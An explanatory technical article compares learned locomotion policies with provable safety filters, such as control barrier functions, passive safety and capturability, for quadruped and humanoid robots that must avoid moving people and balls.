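# Learned locomotion policies and safety filters for legged robots: what each can guarantee around moving obstacles

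## Legged robots, learned controllers and the meaning of a safety guarantee

Four-legged robots (quadrupeds) and two-legged ones (humanoids) are on sale today, and their buyers want to use them around people, vehicles and loose objects that may move towards the robot. To avoid collisions, engineers can train a neural network in simulation until it dodges obstacles well, or they can add a safety filter, a separate module that checks each proposed command and substitutes a safe one if the command fails a mathematical safety condition. The evidence for the network's safety is a measured success rate, whereas the filter has a proof, which holds only if the real robot and its surroundings satisfy the proof's assumptions.

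### The machine

Much of the research uses the Go2, a four-legged robot from the Chinese company Unitree. Unitree's product page, *New Creature of Embodied AI*, lists a weight of about 15 kg, a standing size of 70 by 31 by 40 cm, and a top speed of about 5 metres per second in laboratory tests. It also lists 12 joint motors, the largest with a peak torque of about 45 newton-metres. The robot has force sensors in its feet and carries a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances.

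Each of the Go2's four legs has three driven joints, at the hip, thigh and calf. The trunk can also move in three directions and turn about three axes, and no motor drives those six motions directly. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (Dowdy and Chagas Vaz, 2026) counts 18 degrees of freedom in this way for the Go1, an earlier model with the same layout. The robot's state, the full description of its motion at one instant, includes a position and a velocity for each of the 18, which makes 36 numbers. *MAGICS* (2024), a method for training safety controllers, and *Winning a Won Game* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) both give 36 as the dimension of the Go2's state. A grid with ten points along each dimension would have 10³⁶ points, far too many to check by brute force. People who want to prove something about the robot therefore tend to use a reduced-order model, such as a disc that slides across the floor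 at the commanded velocity.

Modelling a legged robot as a disc leaves out its feet. A quadruped can brake, sidestep or stay upright only by pushing through whichever feet are on the ground, and its equations of motion change every time a foot lands or lifts. A disc stays where it is when it receives a command of zero, but a quadruped in mid-stride still has momentum and has to place its next feet well to avoid a fall. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (Kim, 2026), a tutorial on the misuse of safety theorems, shows that momentum matters even in very simple models. A naive rule that looked only a step or two ahead produced no collisions with fixed obstacles in 100 simulated trials of a disc-like model. Once the model had inertia, the same kind of rule led to collisions in 87 to 93% of trials.

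### How a walking policy learns

A policy is a function, here usually a neural network, that maps what the robot senses to its next action. Reinforcement learning produces one by trial and error. The network acts, a reward function scores the result, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring actions more likely. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz document one complete case on the Go1.

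At each step, the network receives 48 numbers. Twelve of them give the trunk's linear velocity, its angular velocity, the direction of gravity and the velocity the user requested. The other 36 give the position, speed and previous action of each joint. The network returns 12 numbers, one per joint. None of the inputs describes an obstacle, so a walking policy of this kind would follow a velocity command even if it led the robot into a person.

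Training maximises the expected return,

Gₜ = Rₜ + γRₜ₊₁ + γ²Rₜ₊₂ + …,

the sum of all future rewards R with a discount γ, here 0.99. At 50 decisions per second, a reward 1.4 seconds ahead counts about half as much as one now. Terms with weights of 5 to 10 reward the robot for matching the commanded velocity, lifting its feet and keeping a regular gait. Penalties discourage jerky actions, tilting, slipping feet and thighs that touch the ground. The heaviest, with a weight of −100, applies when a joint reaches its position limit, which policies from earlier training runs had done for single time steps. Even so, a penalty is a price, and a policy may pay it wherever the other rewards make up for the loss. Kim calls systems trained in this way "safety-informed" as opposed to safe, and the objection applies just as much to a penalty for collisions.

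The simulator ran 4,096 robots at once on a single graphics card, and 5,000 rounds of training took about three hours. Foot friction varied between robots from 0.4 to 1.1, and the mass of each link varied from 0.8 to 1.3 times its nominal value. Every 10 to 15 seconds, the simulator also pushed the trunk by resetting its velocity to a value of up to 1 metre per second. This technique, domain randomisation, is meant to produce a policy that works across the whole range and so may also work on the real robot, whose exact values are unknown. The policy then ran on the physical Go1 without further training. It tracked velocity commands about as well as Unitree's own controller, with a small lag, and it stumbled but stayed up through three kicks of increasing force.

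### From joint targets to torques

The 12 outputs are not forces. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz multiply each by 0.2 and add it to the joint's angle in the standing pose, which gives a target angle. A proportional-derivative (PD) controller turns the target into a torque,

τ = k_p (q_target − q) − k_d q̇,

where q is the joint's present angle and q̇ its speed. The joint then behaves as if a spring pulled it towards the target while a damper slowed it down. Published gains for these small quadrupeds lie close together: k_p = 20 and k_d = 0.5 on the Go1, 25 and 0.5 in *PROOF* (2026), which trains a Go2 to fall back on a safer behaviour in unfamiliar conditions, and 30 and 0.65 in *Towards Dynamic Quadrupedal Gaits* (2025). With the settings in *PROOF*, an output of 1 at the thigh moves the target by 0.25 radians, which yields 6.25 newton-metres on a joint at rest in the standing pose. The torque limit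 is 30 newton-metres, and the simulated motors respond with a random delay of up to 15 milliseconds. Since the spring is soft, a loaded leg seldom reaches its target, and the policy learns to pick targets for the forces they produce.

A less common design omits the spring. In *Towards Torque-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026), the policy for the larger Unitree B1 outputs torques, which the software clips to what the motors can deliver.

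### The loop with and without a filter

The whole controller forms a loop, and a filter adds one link to it:

- Policy alone: sensors → policy → joint targets → PD controller → torques → legs and ground → sensors.
- With a filter: sensors → planner or high-level policy → nominal command → **safety filter** → permitted command → walking policy → joint targets → PD controller → torques → legs and ground → sensors.

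The nominal command is the command the planner or policy proposes before the filter acts. Without a filter, the policy has to do all the avoidance, so it needs the obstacle's position as an input. *REBot* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) trains a reflex policy with this input to dodge fast objects.

The designer of a safety filter has to choose which layer of control it acts on. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) describes a filter, run on a real Unitree G1 humanoid, that changes only the velocity command (forward, sideways and turning) and leaves the joints to the manufacturer's walking controller. *SAFTER* (2026) describes a similar design for a quadruped, in which a walking policy that no longer learns handles balance. Its filter uses the current lidar scan and recent commands, but not the body's measured velocity.

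*Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) works at a lower level of control, filtering the planned footholds of a Go2. Three times a second, it simulates the next five footsteps in full physics and searches for better ones if it predicts a collision, while the walking policy beneath it continues to update 50 times a second. Oh and colleagues work at a still lower level, filtering the 12 joint targets.

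A safety filter high in the control stack can use a simple model of the robot, such as a sliding disc, but its guarantee then depends on every layer below it. If the filter commands half a metre per second to the left, the robot moves at whatever velocity the walking policy achieves. The difference between the commanded and achieved velocities is the tracking error. A proof for the sliding disc assumes this error is zero unless it includes a bound on the error.

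### The sim-to-real gap

Tracking error would be easier to bound if the simulator were exact. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) distinguishes the reality gap, the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap, the difference between one policy's expected scores in the two, |J_sim − J_real|. When "sim-to-real gap" means that a policy behaves differently on the physical robot, it corresponds to the performance gap. The performance gap can be small even when the simulator is crude, if the policy tolerates the differences.

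Aljalbout and colleagues list several causes of the gap between simulation and reality that directly affect dodging. Simulators commonly model contact as points with simplified friction, whereas real materials deform, stick and slip. They rarely model the battery, whose voltage drops under load, so the real motors may lack the torque for the rapid movements that dodging requires. Simulated people are usually simple agents with preset motion patterns. A policy can also score well by exploiting a simulator error, a strategy that won't work on a real robot.

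*Physical AI* (2026) adds two gaps that engineers overlook more easily. The robot may meet situations that its training never covered, or the simulator may count a behavior as a success when it would fail in reality, such as a dodge that ends in a fall just after the episode closes. Any gap grows in closed loop because each error changes the state from which the next action starts.

Randomised physics helps within the ranges that the designer chose. Better models also help. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz recorded the real joints and trained a small network to reproduce the motors' actual torques, after policies trained without it had transferred badly. Transfer is also a problem for filters. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* lists sensor noise, control delays and differences in dynamics as errors that may appear when a filter is used outside the simulator.

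### Four strengths of safety claim

The word "safe" in this literature covers four kinds of claim.

A *proof under a stated model* is a mathematical argument that no collision can happen from any permitted starting state, under any permitted disturbance. Kim uses the example of a point mass heading for a wall at speed v, with a maximum deceleration a. It can always stop in time if it is at least v²/(2a) from the wall. At 2 metres per second, with a maximum deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, that distance is 0.4 metres.

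A *certificate checked over a whole region of states* applies to the specific function that will run on the robot. An algorithm confirms that this function meets the safety condition at every state in the region, including states that nobody simulated. *Verification and Synthesis of Control Barrier Functions* (2021) provides such a check for systems with polynomial equations and for barrier functions, which stay positive as long as the robot is inside its safe set. The certificate still depends on a model of the robot, but it removes the need to assume that the function has the property the proof requires. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this kind of verification from falsification, which searches for a counterexample and proves nothing if it finds none.

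A *statistical bound with a confidence level* is a limit on the failure rate, calculated from trials drawn at random from a stated range of conditions. It applies only to that range. In simulations by Oh and colleagues, a Go2 using their filter jumped a 25 cm gap, landed and remained safe in 86.9% of 1,000 episodes (95% confidence interval 84.7% to 88.9%).

A *measured success rate* is the share of trials that succeeded. For example, Xu and colleagues' physical Go2 robot avoided the object coming at it in 56% of trials.

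These claims are ordered by logical strength, strongest first, not by their value to somebody standing next to the robot. A proof about a disc does not cover falls, whereas a rate from hardware trials reflects every defect of the motors and the floor, at least under the conditions of those trials. A learned policy by itself supports only claims based on trials. In a table of methods, *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists the closed-loop guarantee of model-free reinforcement learning, the family that includes the walking policy above, as "none intrinsic". More trials reduce the uncertainty but do not amount to a proof. Kim points out that a system with a million successes can fail on the next attempt, and that demonstrations typically rest on ten to a hundred.

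### What "formal" covers

A filter is called "formal" because a theorem supports it, but the theorem holds only under certain conditions. For a barrier function, one condition is that at every state in the claimed safe set, the motors can deliver some command that satisfies the safety inequality. Kim calls a function a candidate if it has only been written down, often from the geometry of the obstacle, and valid once it has been shown to meet this condition. According to Kim, researchers often invoke the theorem without checking the condition. The guarantee is then only that the robot is safe if a safe controller exists.

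Kim simulated a crowd of 20 moving obstacles over 500 episodes, with the robot modelled as a disc that moves exactly as commanded. A learned policy collided in 19.4% of episodes on its own and in 10.8% with a barrier-function filter. A second policy, whose training reward included the barrier condition, collided in 15.6% without the filter and 9.8% with it. The filter helped, but about one episode in ten still ended in a collision, in a setting far easier than any a real quadruped would face. Kim attributes these collisions to obstacles that together impose constraints no single command within the robot's limits can satisfy, and to software that runs in discrete time steps, unlike the continuous model in the theorem.

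The work on the gap-jumping robot shows the same split within one paper. Oh and colleagues prove that their filter, when it uses exact value functions, keeps the robot in states from which the task remains achievable, against every permitted disturbance. They note that the guarantees do not automatically extend to the neural approximations the robot used. In simulation, 131 of the 1,000 episodes failed under pushes of up to 30 newtons from a trained adversary. Some may have begun in states from which no controller could have succeeded, but the proof does not show how many because it covers only the exact value functions.

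For many filters that run on real robots, nobody has verified, in the strict sense, the function that does the checking. Some filters make no attempt at a hard guarantee. Shirwatkar and colleagues argue that unmodelled contacts can easily break the guarantees of barrier functions on reduced-order models. Their alternative treats collisions as heavy penalties in an optimisation and assumes that the shape and position of every obstacle are known in advance. It reduces contacts but puts no limit on them.

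In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), learned filters succeeded in more than 90% of runs under their training conditions, compared with 58.5% for a hand-tuned barrier function. The paper is unusually explicit about what a formal guarantee requires: a static environment, limits on how close a newly seen obstacle can be, an accurate model with full knowledge of the state, a learned barrier that satisfies the safety condition everywhere it should, and an optimiser that never has to relax its constraint. The learned barrier has not yet been verified, and a person walking past the robot is enough to violate the requirement for a static environment.

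## Deciding what the robot can promise near moving obstacles

A guarantee is of little use in a corridor if it no longer holds when somebody walks past. The engineer has to write a requirement that covers moving people and objects before choosing between a filter and a policy, since neither can meet a physically impossible requirement.

The requirement "the robot shall not collide" is too vague to prove. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) note in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* that testers can work with such a sentence, and that its vagueness might even permit a collision when the alternative is worse. A proof needs an unambiguous formula, so the engineer must specify which contacts count as collisions, which obstacles the promise covers, how fast those obstacles move, how far the robot can sense, and how long it takes to respond.

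Whether a collision counts as a failure depends on the safety criterion. Suppose the robot has stopped and a child runs into it. This trial counts as a failure in the avoidance success rate, which is the share of trials in which no moving obstacle touched the robot, but as a success under a rule that only forbids the robot to hit things while it is moving.

### Inevitable collision states

The strongest promise would be that the robot never collides with anything. Fraichard (2007), in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, uses the term inevitable collision state for any state from which every trajectory open to the robot ends in a collision. *The region of inevitable collision*, a textbook section on motion planning, gives the example of a vehicle heading for a wall 2 metres away at 100 km/h, which will hit the wall however it brakes or steers. To never collide, a robot has to avoid these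 states too.

For a fixed object straight ahead, the limit is the stopping distance from Kim's wall example, v²/(2a) at speed v and maximum deceleration a. If the object approaches at a constant speed v_b, stopping is no longer enough. The robot has to brake, reverse and back away at least as fast as the object comes on, for which Fraichard gives the distance

d = (v + v_b)²/(2a).

At 1 metre per second with a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the robot needs 0.25 metres to stop before a wall and about 1.56 metres to avoid a person walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second. It must then keep retreating for as long as the person keeps coming, which requires unlimited free floor behind it.

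For this reason, Fraichard argues that a robot should in general reason over an infinite time horizon, since a collision may lie just beyond any finite one. But over an infinite horizon, a robot cannot guarantee that it will avoid an obstacle whose intentions are unknown. *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments* (Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi, 2012) considers an obstacle about which the robot knows only a maximum speed V. After t seconds the obstacle may be anywhere in a disc of radius Vt. The disc eventually covers the whole floor, so no collision-free trajectory of infinite length exists. By this test, a robot in an otherwise empty hall with one person at the far end is already in an inevitable collision state.

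However, Bouraine and colleagues cite proofs that a robot can always escape if its top speed is a large enough multiple of the obstacles' speed, or if obstacles first appear far enough away, given their number, size and speed. They add that these conditions rarely hold in the real world.

Robots have nevertheless spent long periods in crowds without noticeable trouble. Fraichard examined the collision avoidance of several museum tour guide robots and an automated wheelchair, and found that every method ignored at least one of the robot's dynamics, the future motion of obstacles and the distant future. All the tour guides treated walking visitors as stationary objects. Fraichard conjectures that these robots avoided collisions only because the visitors moved out of their way, and that they might have collided with people who were blind. He did not test this in that paper, but it is a good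 reason to be careful with success rates from attentive crowds, since they partly depend on how well people avoid the robot.

### Promises a robot can keep

Bouraine and colleagues settle for a weaker promise, that the robot will be at rest if a collision happens. They call this passive motion safety, following *Towards Safe Vehicle Navigation in Dynamic Urban Scenarios* (Maček, Vasquez and colleagues, 2009). A state is passively safe if at least one braking trajectory stays free of collisions until the robot stops. The discs around the obstacles then have to grow only for as long as the robot takes to brake, so the look-ahead is finite.

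The robot can keep this promise indefinitely, by induction. A robot at rest automatically has a free braking trajectory, so the argument can start there. If the robot has a free braking trajectory now, it can follow the first part, and the rest is a free braking trajectory for the next moment. So it always has at least one acceptable command. It may choose a different one, such as continuing to walk, if the path to the next decision is clear and the state it reaches there also has a free braking trajectory.

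Bouraine and colleagues deal with limited sensing by treating every point on the edge of the robot's view as a possible moving obstacle. They prove that the robot only needs to consider the edge, because anything further away has to cross it first. This assumption can force the robot to move slowly near blind spots. For example, a robot that brakes at 2 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.1 seconds might pass half a metre from a blind doorway from which a person could emerge at 1.5 metres per second. In the worst case, where robot and person head straight for each other, the robot has to slow to about 0.37 metres per second.

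Mitsch and colleagues proved passive safety with a theorem prover for wheeled robots that drive forwards along arcs. Their robot may accelerate only if the nearest obstacle is further away than

v²/(2b) + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V)),

where b is the braking deceleration, A the maximum acceleration and ε the longest delay between decisions. The first term is the robot's braking distance and the second is the ground that the obstacle covers while the robot brakes. The last term allows for a robot that speeds up throughout the delay and then has to shed the extra speed. If the obstacle is closer than this, the robot has to fall back on a choice that is already known to be safe, such as braking.

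Passive safety allows the robot to stop in a dangerous place, such as just round a corner in front of a cyclist. Under passive friendly safety, the robot must also leave the obstacle enough room to stop. This adds V²/(2b_o) + τV to the required distance, where b_o is the least braking that the obstacle can manage and τ is its longest reaction time. If the two brake equally well and neither has any delay, the total is (v + V)²/(2b), which is also Fraichard's distance for a robot that backs away. In Fraichard's case the robot uses the extra room to retreat, while under passive friendly safety the obstacle uses it to brake.

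For a robot that moves at 1 metre per second, accelerates and brakes at 2 metres per second squared and has a delay of 0.1 seconds, the formulas of Mitsch and colleagues give these distances:

| Promise | Assumption about obstacles | Clearance needed to accelerate |
|---|---|---|
| Static safety: no contact with fixed objects | They never move | 0.47 m |
| Passive safety: no contact while the robot moves | They never exceed 1.5 m/s | 1.52 m |
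| Passive friendly safety: the robot also leaves them room to stop | They also react within 0.5 s and brake at 2 m/s² or more | 2.83 m |

For a ball moving at 4 metres per second, the distance required for passive safety rises to 3.27 metres. Passive friendly safety does not apply, since a ball does not brake. Mitsch and colleagues also define passive orientation safety, which makes the robot responsible only for the region it can observe, so a person who runs into it from behind is at fault.

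All these promises depend on an assumed maximum obstacle speed, which the robot cannot enforce. Some also depend on how the obstacles behave. Bouraine and colleagues show that if every moving thing is passively safe, no collisions happen, because a collision needs at least one party in motion. A warehouse owner could arrange this for a fleet of robots. Around pedestrians, a robot's operator can only hope that they behave this way, and relying on a statistical forecast of where they will walk would make the promise only probabilistic.

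### Stopping on legs

The wheeled robot in these proofs can brake at full strength at any moment, whereas a walking robot depends on where its next feet land. The standard model for working out where they must land is the linear inverted pendulum, a point mass that stays at a constant height h on a weightless leg. With the mass at x and the foot at u, the motion is

ẍ = ω²(x − u), with ω = √(g/h),

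so the mass always accelerates away from the foot. The point ξ = x + ẋ/ω is the capture point. If the foot is exactly there, the mass glides to a stop above it. Otherwise the gap between the capture point and the foot grows by a factor of e^(ωt). For a mass 0.8 metres up that moves at 0.5 metres per second, the capture point is 14 cm ahead of the mass. A robot balanced over the middle of a single 24 cm foot can shift its pressure only 12 cm forwards, so even at this gentle pace it needs another step.

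Capturability counts the steps. In the definition that Kyriakopoulos, Kumbhar and colleagues (2026) use in *Capturability-Aware Footstep Planning in Cluttered Environments*, a state is N-step capturable if the robot can come to a stop from it within N steps and within the limits of its legs and motors. For forward motion, they compute the largest permissible gap between capture point and foot at the start of a step from

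d₀ = 0, d_N = e^(−ωT)(l + d_{N−1}),

where T is the duration of a step and l its greatest length. With h = 0.8 metres, T = 0.4 seconds and l = 0.4 metres, the robot can stop within one step if the gap is at most 9.9 cm, within two if it is 12.3 cm and within three if it is 12.9 cm. The sequence levels off at 13.1 cm, and beyond that no number of steps will help. Quicker steps help much more than additional ones: at T = 0.3 seconds the limit rises to 21.5 cm.

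Kyriakopoulos and colleagues use these limits to restrict where a humanoid may put its feet, so that its centre of mass stays inside an obstacle-free rectangle and the robot can always stop. When a door that was open in the plan turned out to be closed, their simulated robot slowed down and walked in place. The guarantee covers only the pendulum model used for planning, and the planner requires the obstacles to be known in advance.

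The calculation is harder for quadrupeds. According to *Quadruped Capturability and Push Recovery via a Switched-Systems Characterization of Dynamic Balance* (2022), capture points are very difficult to compute for general models of legged robots, which is why so much of the analysis uses the pendulum. A quadruped has a wide base of support with all four feet down, but when trotting it stands on two diagonal feet at a time and has only a thin strip of support between them.

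Bohórquez, Sherikov and colleagues (2016), in *Safe navigation strategies for a biped robot walking in a crowd*, combined the two requirements. Their controller plans 1 to 2.6 seconds ahead. Every plan must avoid people throughout and end in a state from which the robot can stop without another step. If the controller finds no new plan that meets both requirements, the robot carries out the last one that did and stops, similar to the emergency stop that standards require of industrial and care robots. The controller assumes that people keep walking at constant velocity, with an optional margin for error. This is a stronger assumption than a limit on their speed, because a person who suddenly turns towards the robot violates it.

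The simulated biped tried to walk at 0.5 metres per second through crowds of 8 to 32 people who made no attempt to avoid it. When the crowd moved at an ordinary walking pace of 1 to 1.5 metres per second, the robot collided in more than half the trials, whatever the planning horizon or sensing range. Each step took 0.8 seconds, long enough for a person walking at 1.5 metres per second to cover 1.2 metres. The controller could still predict every failure a full planning horizon H in advance, without false alarms, if its sensing range was at least H times the sum of the robot's and the person's speeds. For H = 1.8 seconds and a person walking at 1.5 metres per second, that range is 3.6 metres. With a shorter range, planning further ahead could make matters worse.

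A robot can mostly keep its promise to be at rest before a collision and still be hit often, as a second set of trials shows. In these trials, 16 people walked at 0.5 metres per second, and the robot's uncertainty about their positions and velocities varied. With a strict emergency stop, 27 to 40% of trials ended in failure, although the robot was typically at rest or nearly so when people walked into it. Bohórquez and colleagues then relaxed the rule so that the robot postponed any predicted collision for as long as it could, even if it had no plan to stop in time. Failures fell to between 2 and 19%. When collisions did occur, the robot was usually backing away, so the impact was milder but the robot was not at rest as promised. A third version of the rule also let the robot sacrifice its balance. The robot then avoided nearly all collisions, partly by falling over.

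These numbers make it hard to defend passive safety as the only goal for a biped in a crowd. *Time to Danger, an Alternative to Passive Safety* (Ciocca, Wieber and Fraichard, 2023) proposes a different criterion for the same situation. Passive safety remains attractive because an engineer can state it exactly and prove that it holds, at least for a model.

### A ball at four metres per second

A robot standing in the path of a ball has to move to avoid being hit, since stopping would not protect it. Simple mechanics limits how late it can start moving.

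Suppose the robot must shift 0.5 metres sideways to clear the ball's path. From rest, with constant acceleration a, it covers a distance s in √(2s/a) seconds. At 4 metres per second squared this takes 0.5 seconds. With a delay of 0.1 seconds before the robot begins to move, the total is 0.6 seconds, in which a ball at 4 metres per second travels 2.4 metres. In general, the robot has to detect the ball at a distance of at least

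D = V(δ + √(2s/a)),

where V is the ball's speed and δ the delay. If the robot manages only 2 metres per second squared, it needs about 0.8 seconds and 3.2 metres.

Xu and colleagues break down the success of their reflex policy, REBot, by reaction time, the time between detection and impact. In this example, a robot with a reaction time below 0.6 seconds is in an inevitable collision state, so no controller, learned or formally verified, can prevent the collision. More training doesn't help the policy, and a filter has no safe command to substitute. The only remedies are to detect the ball earlier, respond faster, push harder or need less room, for instance by ducking.

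The figure of 2.4 metres is also optimistic because it leaves out braking. After half a second at 4 metres per second squared, the robot is moving sideways at 2 metres per second and needs another 0.5 metres to stop. If a wall forces it to stop within the first half metre, it must spend half of that distance braking, and the required distance rises to 3.2 metres. The feet also have to keep up with the trunk. In the pendulum model, with the trunk 0.3 metres above the floor, a sideways speed of 2 metres per second puts the capture point 35 cm to the side of the trunk's centre.

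Friction limits how hard the robot can push off the floor. On level ground, a sustained acceleration of 4 metres per second squared requires a friction coefficient of about 0.41, and a floor with half that coefficient allows only 2 metres per second squared. The delay is also easy to underestimate. A lidar that completes ten scans a second can use up the entire 0.1 seconds before it detects the ball, and the software may need several scans to estimate the ball's path. The ball gets 0.4 metres closer with each additional 0.1 seconds of delay.

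### The requirement as a checklist

For a small quadruped in a corridor, the requirement might read as follows. While walking at up to 1 metre per second, the robot will come to rest before any person touches it. It will also step out of the path of any ball that comes into view at least 2.4 metres away, unless a person is in the space it would move into. Whoever builds, trains, verifies or tests the robot then has to show that each of these assumptions holds, or replace it with one that does:

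- A touch anywhere on the body or legs counts as contact. A person's touch is permitted if the robot is at rest, but a ball's never is.
- People move at no more than 1.5 metres per second and balls at no more than 4. A runner is outside the promise.
- People may turn or change speed at any moment within that limit, and nobody has to give way. Balls arrive one at a time, and a sideways shift of 0.5 metres is enough to clear their path.
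- The sensors find every person within 1.52 metres of the robot's body and every ball within 2.4 metres, in all directions. The software treats the edge of any hidden area as a place from which a person may emerge.
- No more than 0.1 seconds pass between the moment an obstacle comes within range and the moment the feet begin to push, even in the slowest cycle of the software.
- The floor and the motors allow 2 metres per second squared of braking and 4 of sideways acceleration. The walking policy delivers both at any point in its stride, with a known bound on its tracking error.
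- From every state that the walking policy enters, the robot can stop without falling, within the braking distance that the formula assumes.
- The robot has a metre of free floor beside it when it dodges: half a metre to clear the ball's path and half a metre to brake.
- The robot starts at rest.

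## Building a filter that can be proved safe

The corridor requirement lists the contacts that the robot must avoid. Enforcing it also requires knowing from which states the robot can still avoid them and which commands preserve that ability. Engineers have three main ways to work this out. A control barrier function (CBF) is a formula chosen in advance, and the filter limits how fast its value can decrease. Hamilton–Jacobi (HJ) reachability computes the largest possible safe set by solving a game against the worst disturbance. A predictive safety filter searches for a safe continuation for each command it receives.

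Each method's proof applies to a model of the robot. The examples below use the sliding disc and assume it has no tracking error.

### Control barrier functions

Let h be a function of the state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. As Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) recount in *Control Barrier Functions*, Nagumo showed in the 1940s that a system stays in such a set exactly when h never decreases at the boundary. A filter built on this rule alone would do nothing until the last instant and then intervene abruptly. Some later methods went to the other extreme and forbade h to decrease anywhere, so a robot could never get closer to an obstacle than it already was. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, adopted a condition between the two:

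ḣ ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. (More generally, any strictly increasing function of h that is zero at zero will do.) Far from the boundary h may fall quickly, close to it only slowly, and at the boundary not at all.

The proof takes two lines. Multiply h by e^(αt) and differentiate:

d/dt (e^(αt) h) = e^(αt) (ḣ + αh) ≥ 0.

So e^(αt) h never drops below its starting value, which means h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt). If h starts at zero or above, it stays there. If noise or a modelling error pushes the robot out of the set, h must rise back towards zero by the same inequality.

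To use the condition as a test on commands, the engineer needs a model of the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, in which the state x changes through a drift f and a command u. The chain rule then gives the rate of change of h. A moving obstacle adds one more term, because h depends on the obstacle's position p_o and changes with its velocity v_o even if the robot does nothing:

∇h·(f + gu) + ∇_o h·v_o ≥ −αh,

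where ∇_o h is the gradient of h with respect to p_o. Everything here except u is known at the moment of decision, and u enters linearly. The inequality therefore cuts the space of commands in two along a straight edge. The filter solves

minimise |u − u_nom|² subject to the inequality,

which returns the permitted command closest to the nominal command u_nom. This is a quadratic program, a kind of optimisation that computers solve very fast. With one obstacle and no limits on u, the solution is a formula: keep u_nom if it satisfies the inequality, and otherwise shift it at right angles to the edge until it just does.

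The theorem requires that the filtered command vary continuously with the state and that the gradient of h not vanish on the boundary. Most importantly, at every state, some command within the robot's limits must satisfy the inequality, a condition that Kim found researchers often leave unchecked. Ames and colleagues also give a converse in the 2019 overview. If any controller can keep the robot inside a closed and bounded set, then the h that describes the set meets this condition there. In principle, the method therefore rules out no such set, and the difficulty is finding a suitable h.

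### Retreating from a ball

Take h to be the distance between robot and ball minus 0.5 metres, with α = 2 per second, and let the ball approach at 4 metres per second. If the robot retreats along the line between them at speed r, the distance changes at the rate r − 4. The condition becomes

r ≥ 4 − 2h.

| h | Distance to the ball | Retreat speed the filter demands |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 2.5 m | 0 (the robot may stand still) |
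| 1.5 m | 2 m | 1 m/s |
| 1.25 m | 1.75 m | 1.5 m/s |
| 0 | 0.5 m | 4 m/s |

If the robot's top speed is 1.5 metres per second, no command satisfies the condition once h falls below 1.25 metres, so the quadratic program has no solution. Even if the robot keeps retreating at full speed, the ball closes at 2.5 metres per second and crosses the 0.5-metre boundary half a second later.

Changing α does not fix the filter. With α = 10, the robot may stand still until h = 0.4 metres, but below 0.25 metres no command it can carry out satisfies the filter. At h = 0, the filter requires the robot to retreat at 4 metres per second whatever α is. So h is only a candidate barrier for this robot and this ball. For a person walking at 1.5 metres per second, the required retreat speed is at most 1.5 metres per second, which the robot can just reach, so the same formula is a valid barrier as long as the robot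 has free floor to retreat over.

The filter also needs the obstacle's velocity, and an error in that velocity weakens the guarantee by a calculable amount. Suppose the person walks at 1.5 metres per second but the sensors report 1.3. The true rate of change then satisfies only ḣ ≥ −2h − 0.2, so h can fall to −0.1 and the gap to 40 cm. In *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016) show that, in general, a robot under disturbances remains inside an enlarged version of the set. An engineer who knows a bound on the error can therefore widen the margin in advance. The same calculation applies to tracking error.

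### Letting the robot step aside

The distance barrier requires high speeds, but a worse defect is that it ignores sidesteps, because it measures only the part of the velocity that points away from the ball. At 1.75 metres, no available command satisfies the filter, yet a sidestep at 1.5 metres per second would let the ball pass with 61 cm between the centres, 11 cm more than the margin requires.

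A sidestep counts towards safety if the barrier depends on the direction of relative motion. *Multi-Agent Obstacle Avoidance using Velocity Obstacles and Control Barrier Functions* (2024) explains the geometry for an obstacle moving at constant velocity. Subtracting the obstacle's velocity from the robot's gives the robot's relative velocity. A collision follows only if this relative velocity points into the cone that has its tip at the robot and just encloses the safety circle around the obstacle. For a circle of radius R at distance D, the cone's half-angle φ is given by sin φ = R/D, so it is 16.6 degrees when R is 0.5 metres and D is 1.75 metres. If the robot stands still, its relative velocity points straight at the ball. Sidestepping at 1.5 metres per second turns the relative velocity by 20.6 degrees, which takes it out of the cone.

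The collision-cone barrier puts this into a formula. With p the vector from robot to obstacle and w the relative velocity,

h = −p·w + |w|√(|p|² − R²).

This equals |p||w|(cos φ − cos θ), where θ is the angle between p and w, so h is non-negative exactly when the relative velocity is outside the cone or on its edge.

The formula solves a second problem too. Many models take accelerations as commands, and the rate of change of a distance contains velocities but no accelerations, so a filter on the distance has nothing to adjust. One remedy is to apply the barrier condition twice over, which gives

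ḧ + (γ₁ + γ₂)ḣ + γ₁γ₂h ≥ 0

with positive constants γ₁ and γ₂. Ames and colleagues describe a simulated biped that crosses stepping stones with barriers of this type, which keep the swinging foot between two circles so that it comes down on the stone. The collision-cone barrier already contains the velocity, so the acceleration appears after a single differentiation.

The proof assumes that the obstacle moves at constant velocity. *Dynamic Collision Avoidance Using Velocity Obstacle-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) lists this assumption as a weakness of velocity obstacles in general, along with their neglect of the robot's speed and acceleration limits. *Sliding Mode Control for Safe Trajectory Tracking with Moving Obstacles Avoidance* (2026) argues that pedestrians in structured environments often move at nearly constant velocity or along arcs. A rolling ball fits the assumption well,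 but the proof does not cover the people in the corridor requirement, who may turn at any moment.

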